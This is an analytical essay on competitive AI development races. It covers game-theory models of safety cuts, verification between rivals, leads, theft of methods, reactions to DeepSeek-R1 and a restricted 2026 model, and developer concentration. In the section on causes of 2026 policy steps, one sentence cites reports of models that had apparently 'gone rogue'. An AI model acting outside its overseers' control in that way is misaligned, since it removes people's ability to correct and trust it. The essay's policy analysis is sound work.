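A false rumor of a gain can do as much damage as a real one. In the worked example, suppose the smaller developer has found nothing, but the leader believes its rival has caught up. The leader then cuts its safety level from 0.25 to 0, which makes disaster certain. It wins the race, but it would have won without the cut.

Something similar happened with long-range missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States responded by building quickly. By 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

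AI developers could make the same mistake. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. A company that buys extra chips in case a rival has made a breakthrough might look as if it had made one itself.

Better monitoring doesn't always solve this. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms can stop permanently, but each fears that the other may never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster. At intermediate trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait to see the other stop first. Very fast detection removes that problem.

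### When rivals can verify

Whether verification makes a race safer depends partly on how much a small lead matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the formula

chance that i wins = exp(m × kᵢ) / [exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)]

where k is capability minus safety and m is "decisiveness". A lead of 0.2 in k gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6, and 98% when m is 20. In their plotted example, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6, and safer when m is below 6. When luck matters more, cutting safety gains a developer less, and rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less.

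AI development probably has features of both cases. Scaling laws make the result of a training run fairly predictable, which suggests high decisiveness. But a slightly better model rarely takes the whole market, and recent leads have lasted only months. Verification therefore seems more likely to help in an ordinary commercial race than in one where developers expect a single winner.

Rivals could check the size of a gain without learning the method. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, including access to its training processes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators could shorten the delay before rivals learn of hidden progress. Confidential reports to regulators could provide some of the same benefit, but they would reassure rivals only if regulators shared the results.

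### Do leaders use their lead for safety?

Some followers keep competing after they fall behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile follower will cut corners while it is behind, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. A private gain that leaves such a rival just behind could be more dangerous than a tie, which is the opposite of the result in the simpler model.

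The losers' systems may also be dangerous, especially when several companies release powerful models. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which both sides' precautions count equally towards overall safety. With enmity of 0.8 and no information about capabilities, each side chooses a safety level 40% lower than if only the winner's precautions mattered, because some of the benefit of its precautions goes to its rival.

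The leader may not slow down either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that pauses lets its rival catch up. It pauses only if safety research isn't too far behind its AI model, because a longer wait would mean too much lost growth and continued risk. A large private gain could put the model so far ahead of safety research that the leader would keep racing.

Experimental evidence on leads is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people compete in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised their own risk of a setback.

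The planned tests found no significant effect of the level of risk or of people's attitudes to risk. In later, exploratory analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round by 80–90%. Being ahead made players safer when both had just played safe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was the opposite. The game also included no shared disasters, so it is better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that leaders become careful.

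### Reactions to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published its method, so R1's release shows how people react when a rival turns out to be closer than they thought, rather than how they react to a secret gain. On 27 January 2025, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. Commentators inferred that investors expected cheaper training to reduce demand for chips. But DeepSeek had published V3's low training cost a month earlier, and the day after the fall the shares rose by about half the percentage they had lost, so the fall was a poor measure of the efficiency gain.

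President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry, while Italy's data-protection regulator blocked the company's app over privacy. The American response resembles the one to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet launch prompted President Eisenhower to prioritize an American satellite program that had been delayed.

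Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 and said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. OpenAI launched o3-mini four days later, but it had already planned to release the model around the end of January, so the launch date doesn't show that it sped up. Altman's statement is evidence of competitive pressure, but neither the statement nor the launch date shows that OpenAI cut safety work.

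### Responses to restricted models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing the model's hacking ability. Two months later, Amodei wrote that it had shown AI to be of "global and national strategic consequence", and that many policymakers were becoming more open to action.

Several public steps followed the restriction:

- In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test early versions of their models, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports.
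- In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the government to support international tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.
- In August, the White House met leading companies to discuss reviewing models before launch.
- In September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes safety audits but no penalties and no limit on speed.

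Showing that Mythos caused these steps is much harder. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) links the August meeting to incidents in which models had apparently gone rogue. Amodei's September essay gives the Hugging Face break-in and faster AI-driven research as the reasons for slowing down. Mythos was also a visible jump in ability, and rivals might respond differently to a hidden reduction in training compute.

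### Few leaders or many

A large private gain could leave only one or two developers at the frontier. The best argument for having fewer developers is that each bears more of the danger it creates, and an agreement has fewer parties to bind and monitor. Armstrong and colleagues find that fewer teams usually means less danger, and suggest encouraging teams to merge. If the leader in the worked example bought the smaller developer that had the tenfold gain, it would have no rival left and could take every precaution. The chance of disaster would then fall from 100% to zero.

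*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that adding developers makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given pace stays the same. Using figures from an AI Futures Project scenario, it assumes that three racing developers would get through a critical period of AI progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%, without removing any developer. These results depend on the assumed figures and are not forecasts.

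The best argument against having fewer leaders is that these models count only disasters. A sole leader might build a system that works perfectly and use it to dominate everyone else, with no rival able to resist. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei ranking AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He pointed to their data centers, expertise and possible influence over tens or hundreds of millions of users.

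A few leaders could also write rules that protect themselves. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's call to slow down came from the company that was winning, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. After the August meeting, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. If the rules stay private, outsiders can't easily tell whether they reduce danger or only reduce competition.

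Having few leaders doesn't guarantee an agreement either. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the leader shares discoveries and the follower gives up one dangerous kind of technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small. A private gain could push the gap outside that range.

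Publishing the gain would preserve more competition. In Gan's model, developers slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish every finding immediately, because nobody can get ahead. Real developers publish late and keep some research private, and publication also gives the method to anyone who might misuse it. Holding several developers to a common rule, with outside checks, therefore seems a better way to reduce accidents than relying on one company to win by a large margin.

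### What theft changes

A lead gives a developer time for safety work only while its method stays secret. In the worked example, the leader's tenfold gain lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%. If the follower steals the method and the leader finds out, the chance returns to 75%. If the leader doesn't find out, it keeps its safety level at 0.5, and the follower can win with a safety level just below 0.3. The chance of disaster is then about 70%, and the follower controls the result.

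A leader that expects theft may also rush to use its advantage before it disappears. Better security would remove that reason to hurry but keep power concentrated for longer. The problem could be worse for a small developer, which may have a method as valuable as any large company's but fewer people to guard it.

Verification creates some risk, because evaluators with access to training code could leak it. They could reduce this risk by checking test results and compute records instead of the code, and by publishing only the size of the gain. Even publishing the size would help rivals a little, because they would know that such a gain was possible.
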